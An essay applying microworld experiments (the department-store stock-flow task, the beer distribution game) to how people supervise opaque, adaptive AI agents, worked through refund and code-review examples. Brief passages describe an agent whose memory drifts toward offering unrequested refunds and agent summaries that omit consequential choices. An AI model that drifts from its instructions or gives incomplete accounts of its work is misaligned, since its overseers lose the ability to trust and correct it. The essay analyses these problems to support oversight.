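# What microworld experiments imply for human supervision of opaque, adaptive AI systems

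## Microworlds and the task of supervising an AI system

A microworld is a computer simulation of a dynamic system that people control in an experiment. The participant might play the mayor of a small town or the head of a fire brigade, making a series of decisions while the computer calculates the consequences. Psychologists have run such experiments since the 1970s. People control these systems poorly, often even after long practice, and make the same kinds of errors across simulations. They misjudge quantities that build up, overreact when results are delayed, overlook side effects and miss slow change.

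Those errors may matter for supervising AI agents, a job that has only recently become common. Companies now give work to these agents, which are language-model systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools such as a database or a payment system. A supervisor monitors the agent and can correct or stop it, but does not do its work step by step. Like participants in a microworld, supervisors can only partly see the system they act on, and often learn much later whether they acted well. But few microworld experiments have included AI, so applying their results to this job is an inference that needs its own support.

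### Why psychologists built simulated systems

In a classic decision experiment, a person makes a single choice, for instance between a sure $3 and an 80 percent chance of $4, and the answer has no effect on the next question. In 1962 the psychologist Ward Edwards described a different kind of decision, made in a sequence, in an environment that may change because of earlier decisions, by itself, or both. Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, trace the interest in such decisions to Edwards.

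A microworld puts such a sequence on a screen. The participant looks up information and decides what to do, the program carries out the decision, the situation changes, and the participant decides again. In WinFire, one of two microworlds in the study *Oh no, the forest is burning!*, the participant sends trucks and helicopters to save three cities and a forest from approaching fires. The fires keep advancing whether or not the participant acts, so doing nothing also affects the outcome.

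Researchers turned to simulations partly because they were disappointed with intelligence tests, which, as Funke notes, predicted performance poorly outside academic settings. Simulations offered a way to study something like real work in the laboratory, though *The Use of Microworlds to Study Dynamic Decision Making* describes some loss of realism as unavoidable. In return, the experimenter gets control that would be impossible in a real town. Having written the equations, the experimenter can give fifty people the same simulated fire and calculate what a better decision would have achieved.

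The simulations vary widely in size. Lohhausen, a simulated town, had more than 2,000 variables and covered ten years of government in ten hours of play. One of Carnegie Mellon University's *Decision-Making Games* consists of a single tank, which the player must keep at a set level. Another simulates a water plant with 23 tanks and 46 pumps, and the player can run only five pumps at a time. Dörner and Funke list five features that make such problems complex: many variables, links between them, change over time, several goals that may conflict, and "intransparency", meaning that the participant cannot see all the variables or their current values.

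### A refund desk run by AI agents

Suppose a retailer uses a group of AI agents to handle refund requests. An agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, and pays or refuses the refund. A small team supervises the agents and can change their instructions, take over a case, or switch them off.

The requests that nobody has settled yet form a stock, a quantity that builds up or drains. Flows are the rates at which a stock fills and empties: here, the new requests per day and the settled requests per day. The arithmetic is that of a bathtub:

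backlog tomorrow = backlog today + new requests − settled requests

If 400 requests arrive each day and the agents settle 380, the backlog grows by 20 a day, or 600 in a month. If arrivals then drop to 390 a day, a chart of new requests slopes downward, but the backlog still grows by 10 a day. Many people expect it to shrink, an error that researchers call stock-flow failure.

Feedback means that a change in a quantity leads to further changes in that same quantity. When the backlog is long, impatient customers write again, their messages count as new requests, and the backlog gets longer. Feedback can also steady a system, as when the team starts more agents whenever the backlog passes a limit.

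A delay is the time between a cause and its visible effect. Suppose an agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer complains to the bank, and the bank's notice reaches the retailer six weeks later. By then the agents have settled about 16,000 more requests and may well have repeated the mistake.

A side effect is an unintended consequence of an action. To clear the backlog, the team tells the agents to pay every claim under $30 without checking. The backlog falls, as intended. Some customers then discover that small claims always succeed, and they send more of them.

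### The supervisor's loop

Thomas Sheridan, who studied how people oversee automated machinery, divided the supervisor's work into five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring, intervening, and learning from the outcome. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) apply these functions to AI agents. Planning and teaching become writing instructions and prompts before the agent starts, and learning becomes inspecting its records afterwards. They argue that monitoring is the weak spot. Reviewing every action removes the benefit of having an agent, but a person who watches only the totals may not notice a harm spread over many small actions until after it has happened.

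While the refund agents are running, the team repeatedly observes the figures and some sample cases, judges what is happening, intervenes or decides not to, and waits for the result. Errors can occur at each step.

At the first step, the team may not notice the problem. If the share of wrongful refusals rises by a tenth of a percentage point each week, no single week looks odd. Engineers' alarms are of little use against silent degradation, a fall in reliability that triggers no alarm. An agent's summary of its own work may also omit the choice that mattered. A supervisor's role also limits what they can observe. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a low-level error in carrying it out. For example, a manager who signs off on the refund policy will not see that an agent looked up the wrong order.

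Stock-flow failure and system neglect both cause errors in judgment. System neglect is the habit of reacting mainly to the latest signals and too little to how noisy the signals are and how often the system changes. A team that has tested its agents on only a handful of cases may also misunderstand how they decide, and if so, it will misread good data.

Interventions have side effects. The best-known examples come from the students who governed Lohhausen and those who ran Tanaland, a simulated African region, and who created new problems by solving existing ones. When an intervention brings no immediate improvement, the team is tempted to intervene again while the first correction is still taking effect. Players of the beer game, a simulated supply chain, do this with their orders. If the refund agents pass cases to other agents with a delay at each handover, the swings caused by these repeated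 corrections can grow along the chain.

The loop as a whole can have two problems. It may be too slow. According to *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), an arrangement in which the person arrives after the consequential change is not control. The agents may also have changed while the team was waiting, so that the result describes a system that no longer exists. This classification is coarse compared with that of Dörner and Güss (2022), who distinguish 24 errors in *Human error in complex problem solving and dynamic decision making*.

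### Opaque and adaptive systems

An opaque system lets people see its inputs and outputs but not its internal workings. The refund team sees the customer's message and the agent's decision. The agent produces that decision through a calculation with billions of numerical parameters, which engineers can print out but only partly explain. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists this limited understanding as an obstacle to human oversight, along with the agents' speed and scale.

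This opacity goes deeper than the intransparency of a microworld. A mayor of Lohhausen could not see the equations that ran the town, but the experimenter could have shown them. No one has an equivalent set of equations to show the supervisor of an AI agent.

An adaptive system changes its behaviour with experience, with updates or with the reactions of others. A refund agent can change in all three ways. The company that supplies its language model replaces the model with a new version, customers learn which wording gets a claim paid, and many agents keep a memory of past cases. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how such a memory can mislead an agent. The agent stores the cases that earned good feedback and later retrieves those that resemble a new case, so it turns something that worked in particular circumstances into a general habit.

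*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports a simulation of 100 rounds of exchanges between a customer-service agent and its users. The agent came to associate refunds with high ratings, although nobody had changed its instructions. In the paper's example, a service agent offers refunds that no customer has requested. The shift could also be abrupt, set off by particular incidents in the agent's memory, which is a problem for a supervisor who expects gradual drift. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows that the mechanism exists but not how common it is at real refund desks.

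Both properties affect what a supervisor can know about the system. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) argues that good supervision depends on a usable mental model of the system's present state, its likely next actions and the limits of its performance. When the system has persistent memory and changes its plans during the task, the supervisor has to model something that keeps changing.

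### How far the laboratory resembles the job

The argument for applying microworld findings to AI supervision is that the two tasks have a similar structure. Both involve delays and conflicting goals. The retailer, for example, wants refunds to be quick, cheap, fair and hard to cheat, and each of these goals conflicts with another. Both tasks also have hidden state. A customer who gives up on a refund looks the same on the chart as a satisfied one, because both drop out of the backlog.

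If people misjudge a backlog when they can see the flows into and out of it and the rules stay fixed, they are unlikely to do better when they must estimate the flows and the rules change. But laboratory participants usually work alone with a screen, while a supervisor can have software calculate the backlog. Errors that software can't fix, such as impatience during a delay, are therefore a better guide to what a well-equipped team will do than errors of arithmetic.

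Some differences favour the supervisor of AI agents. A supervisor can ask an agent why it refused a claim, whereas participants in the Lohhausen experiment could not ask the simulated town why unemployment had risen. An engineer can also log the agent's actions, and can test a new rule by running yesterday's 400 requests through a copy of the agent before the rule affects any customer.

Each of these advantages is smaller than it looks. The agent's explanation is itself an output of the opaque system, and Baum and colleagues warn that talking to an agent, unlike talking to a subordinate, is not guaranteed to correct its underlying dispositions. Logs are long, and finding the important line in them takes skill. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test of whether a monitor can find both the consequential choices that an agent did not bring to its user's attention and evidence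 that the user can check. A rerun repeats only the agents' side, so it misses how customers behave once they hear that small claims always succeed.

Other differences make the laboratory results a less certain guide. Many participants were students with no experience of the job they were playing and nothing to lose by doing it badly. Sessions were also short. In MicroDYN, a psychological test made up of small simulations, people get three minutes to explore a system of a few linear equations. Dörner and Funke object that people can master it with the simple strategy of varying one thing at a time, and they doubt that an hour in the laboratory can capture the kind of problems politicians and managers face. Most microworlds also keep their equations fixed, so we can learn little from them about systems that adapt.

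The difference I would weigh most heavily is one of role.

The difference in role may matter most. In a typical microworld the participant controls the system directly, as when the head of the fire brigade sends out each truck. A supervisor instead sets rules for agents, which then act. The refund team still controls the backlog, but with one more layer between its decision and the effect, so findings about stocks and delays plausibly apply to it. Microworlds are much less useful for studying the tedium of watching a machine that is nearly always right.

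### Three kinds of evidence

The evidence on supervising automated systems comes from conventional automation, meaning autopilots, process plants and other machines that follow rules their engineers wrote. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued, without reporting an experiment, that automating an industrial process may enlarge the problems with its human operator, who remains responsible for abnormal conditions. Later human-factors research, summarised in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, found that operators pay less attention as a system becomes more reliable and are less prepared to step in when something goes wrong. These operators had the same role as a supervisor of AI agents, but their machines did not learn new behaviour from users' ratings, as some AI systems do.

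Microworlds are best at showing cause and effect. An experimenter can lengthen a delay, keep everything else the same and measure how much worse people do. These results describe human performance in the microworld, and they apply to supervising an AI system only to the extent that the two tasks are alike.

Studies of AI agents themselves don't need this analogy, but they are recent and their settings are particular. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) examined how software developers oversee the agents that write code for them. The developers monitored little in real time. They set limits before the agent began, planned the task with it and reviewed the product afterwards, so most of their observing came after the work was done. Developers can run a program to see whether it works, while a refund team has no equally quick way to test whether a refusal was fair.

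In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, Parakh and Feigh (2026) analysed how 26 people played a naval battle game lasting up to seven minutes. Each minute, players divided five aircraft between attack and defence, with a separate AI program advising on each task. Players saw the final score only at the end. They changed their strategy more after a bad game than after a good one, and they often blamed the wrong adviser. The advisers had learned this one game by trial and error and were not language models, and the players made every allocation themselves. The study is therefore microworld evidence about people who take advice from AI, and only indirect evidence about people who supervise it.

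## Judging quantities that build up

The bathtub arithmetic of the refund team's backlog holds for any stock:

stock now = stock before + inflow − outflow

Net inflow is inflow minus outflow. A stock peaks when its net inflow turns from positive to negative, which can be long after the inflow has peaked. Seeing this requires no calculus, yet stock-flow failure is common even among well-educated adults looking at a graph of both flows.

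### The department store task

The usual test fits on a sheet of paper. *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation?* (Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman, 2008) used a graph with two jagged lines, one for the number of people entering a department store in each of 30 minutes and one for the number leaving. Participants say when the most people entered, when the most people left, and when the store held the most and the fewest people, or they can tick a box marked "can't be determined". The task is much simpler than a microworld because participants control nothing and the graph never changes.

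The questions about entering and leaving only require finding the peaks of the two lines, at minutes 4 and 21. Finding when the store is fullest requires noticing that the entering line is above the leaving line until minute 13 and below it afterwards, so the store fills until minute 13 and then empties. It is emptiest at minute 30, because the area between the lines is twice as large after the crossing as before it, which means the store loses more people after minute 13 than it gained before. The researchers asked twelve members of MIT's support staff which area was larger, and all twelve answered correctly.

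The participants in the baseline experiment were 173 graduate students in a course at MIT's business school. All had taken calculus, and 71 percent had a degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Nearly all could read the graph, with 96 percent finding the minute with the most arrivals and 95 percent the minute with the most departures. But only 44 percent could tell when the store was fullest, and 31 percent when it was emptiest.

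### The correlation heuristic

Twenty-nine percent of the students wrongly thought the store was fullest at minute 8, when arrivals exceed departures by the most, and 30 percent wrongly thought it was emptiest at minute 17, when departures exceed arrivals by the most. Only 3.5 percent chose minute 4, when arrivals peak, as the fullest moment. Most of the students who made these mistakes evidently knew that both flows matter, but they confused how fast the store was filling with how full it was.

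Cronin and colleagues attribute such answers to the correlation heuristic, the belief that a stock should look like its inflow or net inflow. They tested this directly by asking 282 students to sketch the number of people in the store over the whole half hour, giving each student one of eight pairs of flows. Just over half drew the right shape. Seventy-one percent of the wrong drawings had exactly the shape of the inflow or net inflow.

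One of the eight pairs resembles what a supervisor sees when demand eases. The inflow falls steadily but stays above the outflow until the last minute, so the stock keeps rising, more and more slowly. Forty-four percent of the students who had this pair drew the stock wrongly, but only a third of the wrong drawings showed a straight decline. So about one student in seven concluded that the stock was falling because the inflow was, which would be the dangerous mistake for a supervisor. This mistake could well be more common among people with less mathematical training. Still, nearly half of the wrong drawings were straight rising lines, with the right direction but the wrong shape, and many of the errors behind a low score on these tasks would do a supervisor little harm.

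In *Understanding the building blocks of dynamic systems*, Cronin and Gonzalez (2007) doubt that people are only matching shapes. They suggest that people do calculate, but take the stock to be inflow minus outflow and forget what was already there. A result from the later study fits this explanation well. Thirty-seven undergraduates saw a graph of a store that starts empty, with ten people entering and five leaving every minute, and wrote down how many were inside after each minute. Eighteen got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25.

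The heuristic sometimes works. If the net inflow grows exponentially, so does the stock, and the two curves have the same shape. A company whose use of AI agents is growing this way could judge its backlog from the shape of the inflow and be roughly right for a long time. The heuristic would fail when growth slowed, which is also when people would most want to believe that the backlog is shrinking.

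### Attempts to make the task easier

The students may have had too much data to handle, disliked the graph, or not tried, so Cronin and colleagues varied each of these factors. The groups came from different universities, so the scores are best compared within a group.

| Version of the task | Participants | Right on fullest | Right on emptiest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30-minute line graph (baseline) | MIT graduate course | 44% | 31% |
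| 12-minute line graph | MIT graduate course, later term | 52% | 41% |
| 12-minute bar graph | same | 69% | 55% |
| 12-minute table of numbers | same | 54% | 45% |
| 12 minutes described in words | same | 47% | 42% |
| Store | Carnegie Mellon undergraduates | 22% | 17% |
| Bathtub | same | 23% | 31% |
| Distance between two cars | same | 38% | 31% |
| No reward for correct answers | George Mason undergraduates | 19% | 22% |
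| Early departure for correct answers | same | 16% | 13% |

Cutting the data from 30 minutes to 12 made no reliable difference. Cronin and Gonzalez had simplified the graph further, to two parallel straight lines with five points each, so that the task required only adding and subtracting small numbers. Only 37 percent of participants identified the fullest minute, so overloaded memory is unlikely to explain the errors.

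The bar graph looks like an improvement on the line graph, though with about 64 people in each group the difference could be chance. The display had a clearer effect on the kind of mistake people made. Among those who failed to identify the fullest minute, 44 percent of the line-graph group chose the minute with the greatest net inflow, against 16 percent of the bar-graph group and 3 percent of those with a table. Most people who got it wrong with bars or a table, where that tempting answer is harder to see, ticked "can't be determined" instead.

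A familiar setting did not measurably help either, even when the stock was water in a bathtub. With 13 to 18 people per story, that experiment could have detected only a large effect. Cronin and Gonzalez got the same result from 81 students, some of whom read about a bank account instead of a store. Telling half of the students that researchers would inspect their answers and compare them with those from other highly ranked schools also had no effect.

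As a more tangible reward, the motivation experiment let students leave as soon as all four answers were right. Otherwise they had to stay for up to an hour. They did no better on their first attempt than students without the incentive. They then learned which answers were wrong, but not why, and tried again. Many did not believe they had been wrong. On the second attempt, only 4 of the 27 who had missed the fullest minute found it. By the end of the hour, 81 percent had correctly identified the fullest minute and 84 percent the emptiest. Some of that improvement may come from trial and error, since students told only that an answer was wrong could work through the other likely minutes.

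Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter (2010), in *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure*, tested whether experience in a field helps people judge quantities that build up. They gave 180 medical students and 180 other students the same graph with one of six stories, four of them medical. The medical students did better overall: 29 percent correctly identified when the stock was highest, against 13 percent of the others. But their advantage came largely from the stories that needed no medical knowledge, such as the one about a department store, where they scored 69 percent against 27. Among the medical stories, they did clearly better only on body fluids, which doctors have to balance in their patients, scoring 33 percent against 3. The two groups were about level on bone tissue, at 14 and 13 percent, and almost everyone failed on blood glucose and body temperature.

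The medical students had on average only a year and a half of training, so the comparison provides little evidence about experienced doctors, or about engineers who have managed review queues for years. The students also answered online while the others used paper, which weakens the comparison further. The results still suggest that knowing a subject is not enough for people to recognize the stocks in it.

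### Whether the questions cause the failure

Hämäläinen, Luoma and Saarinen argue in *On the importance of behavioral operational research* that the department store task misleads people who understand accumulation. Questions about the busiest minutes direct attention to the peaks of the lines. The "can't be determined" box suggests that the problem may have no answer. Anyone who tries to add up the people in the store gets stuck because the graph does not give the starting number. On this view, the task is a puzzle that requires a particular insight, and failing it shows little about whether a person knows that a tub fills when more water enters than leaves.

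They tested the argument by rewriting the questionnaire. In their first experiment, with 69 engineering students, the new version had smoother curves, no questions about peak flows and no "can't be determined" box. It began by asking when the number of people in the store increased and when it decreased. Eighty-one percent answered this question correctly, and 88 percent then identified the minute when the most people were in the store, compared with 41 percent with the original questionnaire.

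In their largest experiment, with 219 students, however, the new version made almost no difference. It again left out the peak-flow questions and the box, and it asked directly about increase and decrease, but it kept the jagged curves. Fifty-eight percent of students found the fullest minute, against 57 percent with the original. In a further experiment, two of three other rewordings produced a reliable gain over the original. The wording evidently matters in some conditions, but these results do not show which change is responsible for the improvement.

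In *Graphical features of flow behavior and the stock and flow failure*, Gonzalez, Qi and colleagues (2017) tested the part of the objection about the curves more thoroughly. They drew 18 versions of the graph, varying where the lines crossed and how much the areas between them differed. The 957 online participants first judged which area was larger and were right about 98 percent of the time. They then answered the standard questions about one of the graphs, and only 18 percent identified the fullest minute and 13 percent the emptiest. No version of the graph led to reliably better answers than another, and people who judged the areas more accurately did no better on the stock questions. The participants had less education than the MIT students, which may explain the low scores but not the lack of a reliable difference between graphs.

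Gonzalez and colleagues kept the original questions and the box, so their result is not evidence against the claim about wording. Other work gives that claim some support. In *How important is abstraction for understanding accumulation in environmental problem solving?*, a study of 353 students, a format that directed attention to the overall pattern improved answers, provided the whole task used that format. More radical changes to the display may also help. *Does Modification of Representation Format Affect Stock–Flow Thinking?* reports better performance with pictures that show each flow as the amount added or removed per unit of time. In *Understanding stocks and flows through analogy*, Gonzalez and Wong (2011) found that practice in comparing problems can also reduce the failure when the problems behave alike.

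The baseline figures therefore probably overstate how many people lack the concept. This is only modestly reassuring, because a supervisor looking at a chart of weekly submissions has to think of the right question unprompted. A team could supply the prompt by putting "Is more coming in than going out?" at the top of its weekly report.

### A backlog of unreviewed code

Suppose a software company uses AI agents to write code changes, and human reviewers check each change before it goes into the product. The reviewers start with no backlog and clear 100 changes a week. Over seven weeks, the agents submit 100, 120, 140, 120, 110, 100 and 90 changes.

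| Week | Submitted | Reviewed | Net inflow | Backlog at end of week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 120 | 100 | +20 | 20 |
| 3 | 140 | 100 | +40 | 60 |
| 4 | 120 | 100 | +20 | 80 |
| 5 | 110 | 100 | +10 | 90 |
| 6 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| 7 | 90 | 100 | −10 | 80 |

Submissions and net inflow both peak in week 3, but the backlog peaks in weeks 5 and 6, at 90. A manager who uses the correlation heuristic will wrongly conclude that the worst is over by week 4. In week 7 the agents submit fewer changes than in any earlier week, yet the backlog is as large as it was in week 4. If submissions stay at 90 a week, the backlog will take another eight weeks to clear.

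The number of changes submitted each week is the misleading figure on the dashboard. By week 5 it has fallen by a fifth from its peak, so the manager might reasonably move a reviewer to other work. If that cuts reviews to 90 a week, the backlog reaches 100 in week 6 and stays there in week 7. A chart of completed reviews would not have helped either, since it is flat at 100 a week until the reviewer leaves.

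This example is only arithmetic, and the experiments behind it tested people without AI agents. A dashboard can display the backlog so that the manager doesn't have to calculate it, but the choice of chart can still change what people conclude. In *Judgments Based on Stocks and Flows*, Spiller, Reinholtz and Maglio (2019) showed people American employment figures for 2007 to 2013, either as the total number of jobs or as the monthly gain or loss. People who saw the monthly changes judged that President Obama had a positive effect on the economy in his first year, while people who saw the totals judged that he had a negative one. Jobs were still disappearing that year, but more slowly. In another of their experiments, difficulty understanding the data explained only part of such differences.

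The code-review team has the same choice in week 5, when submissions are falling and the backlog is at its highest, and it needs both figures. The backlog determines how long a new change will wait, about four and a half working days at 100 reviews a week. The net inflow shows whether that wait is about to get longer. Changes that reviewers have sent back and the agents have not yet resubmitted are also part of the supply line, but neither figure includes them.

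### Stocks that are harder to count

A review queue is an easy stock to measure because the software already keeps a list, but permissions take more work. Somebody grants a permission each time an agent needs access to a folder or a payment system, and the stock of live permissions falls only when somebody revokes one. A company that grants 40 permissions in January, 20 in February and 10 in March and revokes none has added 70 by the end of March. A chart of new grants would make the company look as if it were becoming stricter, because new grants fell each month while the total kept rising.

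Agents that write to a customer database also create a stock of unverified records. This stock grows whenever agents write records faster than people check them, even if people check many records each day.

Errors in an agent's memory are the hardest to count, because a wrong entry looks like a correct one. Suppose the refund agents store 200 notes a day about past cases, 2 percent of them wrong, and the staff find and delete one wrong note a day. The memory gains three wrong notes a day, or 90 in a month. If the company then halves the error rate to 1 percent, the memory still gains one wrong note a day. The share of wrong notes may fall, because correct ones accumulate faster, but the number an agent could retrieve keeps growing. Staff who check only today's notes would see the improvement but miss the old errors. They have to sample from the whole memory to estimate how many wrong notes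 the agents are working from.

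## Overcorrection when results arrive late

A person who can read a backlog correctly may still control it badly if corrections take time to work. Suppose the code-review manager asks for two more reviewers in March and they start in May. In April the request has not yet affected the backlog, so the manager is tempted to ask for two more.

Overcorrection is partly separate from stock-flow failure. In *Illuminating the Logic of Stock Management Failure*, Strohhecker gave 79 business students stock-flow questions and a simulated factory in which goods took three weeks to produce. Students who understood accumulation better ran the factory somewhat better, but the link almost vanished after Strohhecker controlled for intelligence and knowledge of economics. Most of the evidence on overcorrection comes from another microworld, the beer distribution game.

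### The beer game

Four players run a supply chain as retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory. Beer moves from the factory towards the retailer, and orders move the other way. In each simulated week, a player receives a shipment from the supplier and an order from the customer, ships as much as the stock allows, and records any shortfall as a backlog. The player then decides how many cases to order, which is the only decision that week. The factory places its order with its own production line.

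An order takes two weeks to reach the supplier and the beer takes another two to arrive, so a player waits at least four weeks, and longer if the supplier has run out. The factory always waits three weeks. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case of backlog costs a dollar. The team tries to keep its total cost low, but the players may not talk to each other. Only the retailer sees what customers buy, and the others see only the orders they receive.

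*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper published as a journal article in 1989, analysed games played by MIT students and business executives. The players kept their records by hand, and only 11 of 48 games were free of serious bookkeeping errors, which left 44 players to analyse. The discarded games tended to have slightly larger swings, so the results make the players look slightly better than they were.

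Every player began with 12 cases in stock. Customers bought four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 until the game stopped at about week 36. This increase was the only outside disturbance.

The average team ran up costs of $2,028. A computer using a simple ordering rule, with the same limited information and the best settings Sterman could find, would have spent $204. Stocks and orders rose and fell in a cycle of about 21 weeks. Players typically ran out of beer, built up a backlog that peaked at 35 cases on average, and a few weeks later had a glut of about 40. The swings in orders grew with each link in the supply chain away from the customer, a pattern known as the bullwhip effect.

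| Average of 11 games | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest weekly order (cases) | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Week of largest order | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |

When customers raised their orders by four cases a week, the factory responded by raising its own by 28. The factory's orders peaked 15 weeks after the customers' increase.

### Sterman's ordering rule

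To find out what the players were doing wrong, Sterman fitted a rule to each player's orders:

order = max(0, expected demand + α(desired stock − stock − β × supply line))

Expected demand is what the player expects the customer to order next. Stock is the number of cases on hand minus any backlog, so it can be negative. The supply line is the beer the player has ordered but not yet received. Desired stock is the player's target, including whatever part of the supply line the player takes into account. The max(0, …) is there because players can't order a negative number of cases.

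α is the share of the gap between target and stock that the player tries to close in one week, and β is the share of the supply line that the player counts. At β = 1, the player counts a case on its way as much as a case in the storeroom. A player with β = 0 forgets each order until it arrives, like the diner in Sterman's example who orders another dinner each time the waiter passes because the first has not come yet.

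On average, the rule accounted for 71 percent of the variation in a player's orders, though players need not have calculated it. The average β, the share of the supply line a player counted, was 0.34, and only five players counted more than two-thirds. The best settings were α = 1 and β = 1.

One factory player ignored the supply line (β = 0) and tried to close about two-thirds of the gap each week. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, this player's rose from 4 to 50, and the factory later had 69 cases it could not sell. Another factory player counted the whole supply line. That player's distributor raised its orders further, to 50 cases, but the factory's orders rose by less than the distributor's.

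### A rise in demand, worked by hand

Suppose customers begin to take eight cases a week instead of four, and the player foresees this, so expected demand is eight from the start. Suppose also that α is 0.5, the supplier never runs out, and beer ordered in week 1 arrives in week 5.

In week 1 four cases arrive and eight leave, so the stock falls from 12 to 8, with another 12 cases on the way. A player with β = 0 and a target of 12 orders 8 + 0.5 × (12 − 8) = 10. A player with β = 1 needs a target that also covers the supply line, 12 + 12 = 24, and so orders 8 + 0.5 × (24 − 8 − 12) = 10 as well.

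In week 2 the stock falls to 4. The player with β = 0 sees a bigger gap and orders 8 + 0.5 × (12 − 4) = 12. The player with β = 1 also counts the 18 cases now on the way and orders 8 + 0.5 × (24 − 4 − 18) = 9.

| Week | Order, β = 0 | Stock, β = 0 | Order, β = 1 | Stock, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| 3 | 14 | 0 | 8.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 16 | −4 | 8.3 | −4 |
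| 5 | 15 | −2 | 8.1 | −2 |
| 6 | 13 | 2 | 8.1 | −1 |
| 7 | 10 | 8 | 8.0 | −0.5 |
| 8 | 6 | 16 | 8.0 | −0.3 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 23 | 8.0 | −0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 28 | 8.0 | −0.1 |
| 11 | 0 | 30 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 28 | 8.0 | 0 |

The two players' stocks are identical until week 5, because nothing ordered after the rise has arrived yet. In week 4 the player with β = 0 is short by 4 cases, has 36 on the way, and orders 16 more. Over the twelve weeks this player pays $79.50 and the other about $14. The supplier of the player with β = 0 sees orders climb to 16 and then stop, although customers bought 8 cases every week. If that supplier also ignores the supply line, the next swing will be larger.

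### When players know the demand

Sterman's players did not know that demand would double, so some overordering might have been a sensible precaution. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, ruled out this explanation by telling 44 business students, in 11 teams, that customers were equally likely to order any number of cases from zero to eight each week. This information stayed on the board throughout. The best policy was in effect to pass on each order as it came, so order variance should not have grown from one player to the next, but it grew in 82 percent of these steps.

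All 44 players gave less weight to the supply line than to their stock. An extra case in stock reduced the average player's order by about 0.25 cases, while an extra case on the way reduced it by 0.03. A player following the best policy would have ordered one case fewer in either situation. In an informal session with 16 people at a meeting of logistics managers, 15 also underweighted the supply line, even though many already knew the game.

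Croson and Donohue then let another 44 students see a chart of all four players' stocks, updated every week. The variance of orders fell by about half for distributors and by 37 percent for factories, but it barely changed for retailers and wholesalers. Variance still grew in 69 percent of the steps along the chain, and 42 of the 44 players still underweighted the supply line. The chart probably helped the players near the factory anticipate their customers' orders, but it showed stocks and backlogs, not the beer in transit.

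The size of this benefit is uncertain. *Replication Report for "Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect"* (Katok and Hyndman, 2023) describes a repeat of the comparison with 484 students at two universities. Orders were steadier at both when the stock figures were shared, but the difference was statistically significant at only one.

In *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2014), Croson, Donohue and colleagues made the task even easier. Customers bought exactly four cases every week, and every player knew it. A team that ordered four cases a week would have had no costs. Yet 72 percent of the players ordered some other amount before anything had gone wrong, and some explained that they wanted spare stock in case their teammates made mistakes. The median β was 0.08.

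Another group received the best rule in writing, with an explicit instruction to add outstanding orders to the stock on hand. Their median β was hardly any better, at 0.10, but the typical swing in orders shrank by about two-thirds. The players may have reacted more calmly because they expected their teammates to behave sensibly. Their median α was 0.28, against 0.47 without the instruction, although that difference could be due to chance. In a simulation, lowering α alone by this much cut the factory's first peak from 16 cases to 10, so people who ignore the supply line do less damage if they correct gently.

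Fu and Gonzalez found that people got significantly better at the beer game when they played it repeatedly, but a supervisor who waits six weeks for each result gets fewer than nine rounds of practice a year. Handing the decision to a language model may not solve the problem either. *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026) reports that models playing the game also fail to count the whole supply line.

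### Why players blame the customer

After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what customers had bought. Most drew a large wave that rose from four cases a week to a peak of between 12 and 40 and then collapsed. Customers' purchases had actually changed only once, by a small amount. Some players refused to believe this, and few suggested that their own decisions had caused the swings.

The mistake is understandable, because a factory player does see orders soar and then dry up. But the factory's own behaviour causes part of that swing. When the factory runs out of beer, the distributor waits longer for deliveries, watches its stock fall, and orders more, which looks like new demand. By the time the glut arrives, the player's own panic buying is weeks in the past, while the customer's cancelled orders are right in front of them. MIT Sloan, which now runs the game online, presents it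 as a lesson in how such misjudgments of other people reinforce themselves and erode trust.

Better forecasts would not have prevented the overshoot, though players who blame the customer want them. In the worked example, the player with β = 0 predicted demand perfectly, and the stock still rose to 30 cases, 18 more than the target.

### Tightening an approval threshold twice

A supervisor of AI agents can make the same error with a rule instead of an order. Suppose the refund agents may pay up to $100 without a person's approval. About 60 fraudulent refunds go through each week, and the manager wants no more than 45. Staff discover the fraud only when they open the returned parcels, six weeks after the payment.

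Each $20 cut in the threshold would prevent 15 of these refunds a week, so one cut is enough. Each cut would also send 40 more requests a day to the human approvers, who can handle 60 more. The manager lowers the threshold to $80. Two weeks later the report still shows 60 such refunds, so the manager lowers the threshold to $60, and after another two weeks to $40.

When the effect of the first cut appears in week 6, the approvers are receiving 120 extra requests a day and 1,120 are waiting. The fraud figure has reached its target of 45 and is on course to fall to 15. If the manager panics about the queue and restores the $100 limit, the figure will keep falling for several weeks, as if the looser limit were safe, before it climbs back to 60. A manager who sees only the chart could easily blame a wave of fraudsters or an agent that has become erratic.

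In Sterman's terms, this manager has a β of zero and ignores the supply line, which here consists of fraud reductions already set in motion but not yet visible. The example is hypothetical, and the evidence comes from people ordering simulated beer, not from managers of AI agents. I still expect those managers to make the same error, because people kept making it when the researchers made the game much simpler than any refund desk.

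### A list of changes still taking effect

The remedy follows from the rule. Before making another correction, the manager should subtract what earlier corrections have yet to deliver:

remaining gap = current figure − target − expected effect of changes still on the way

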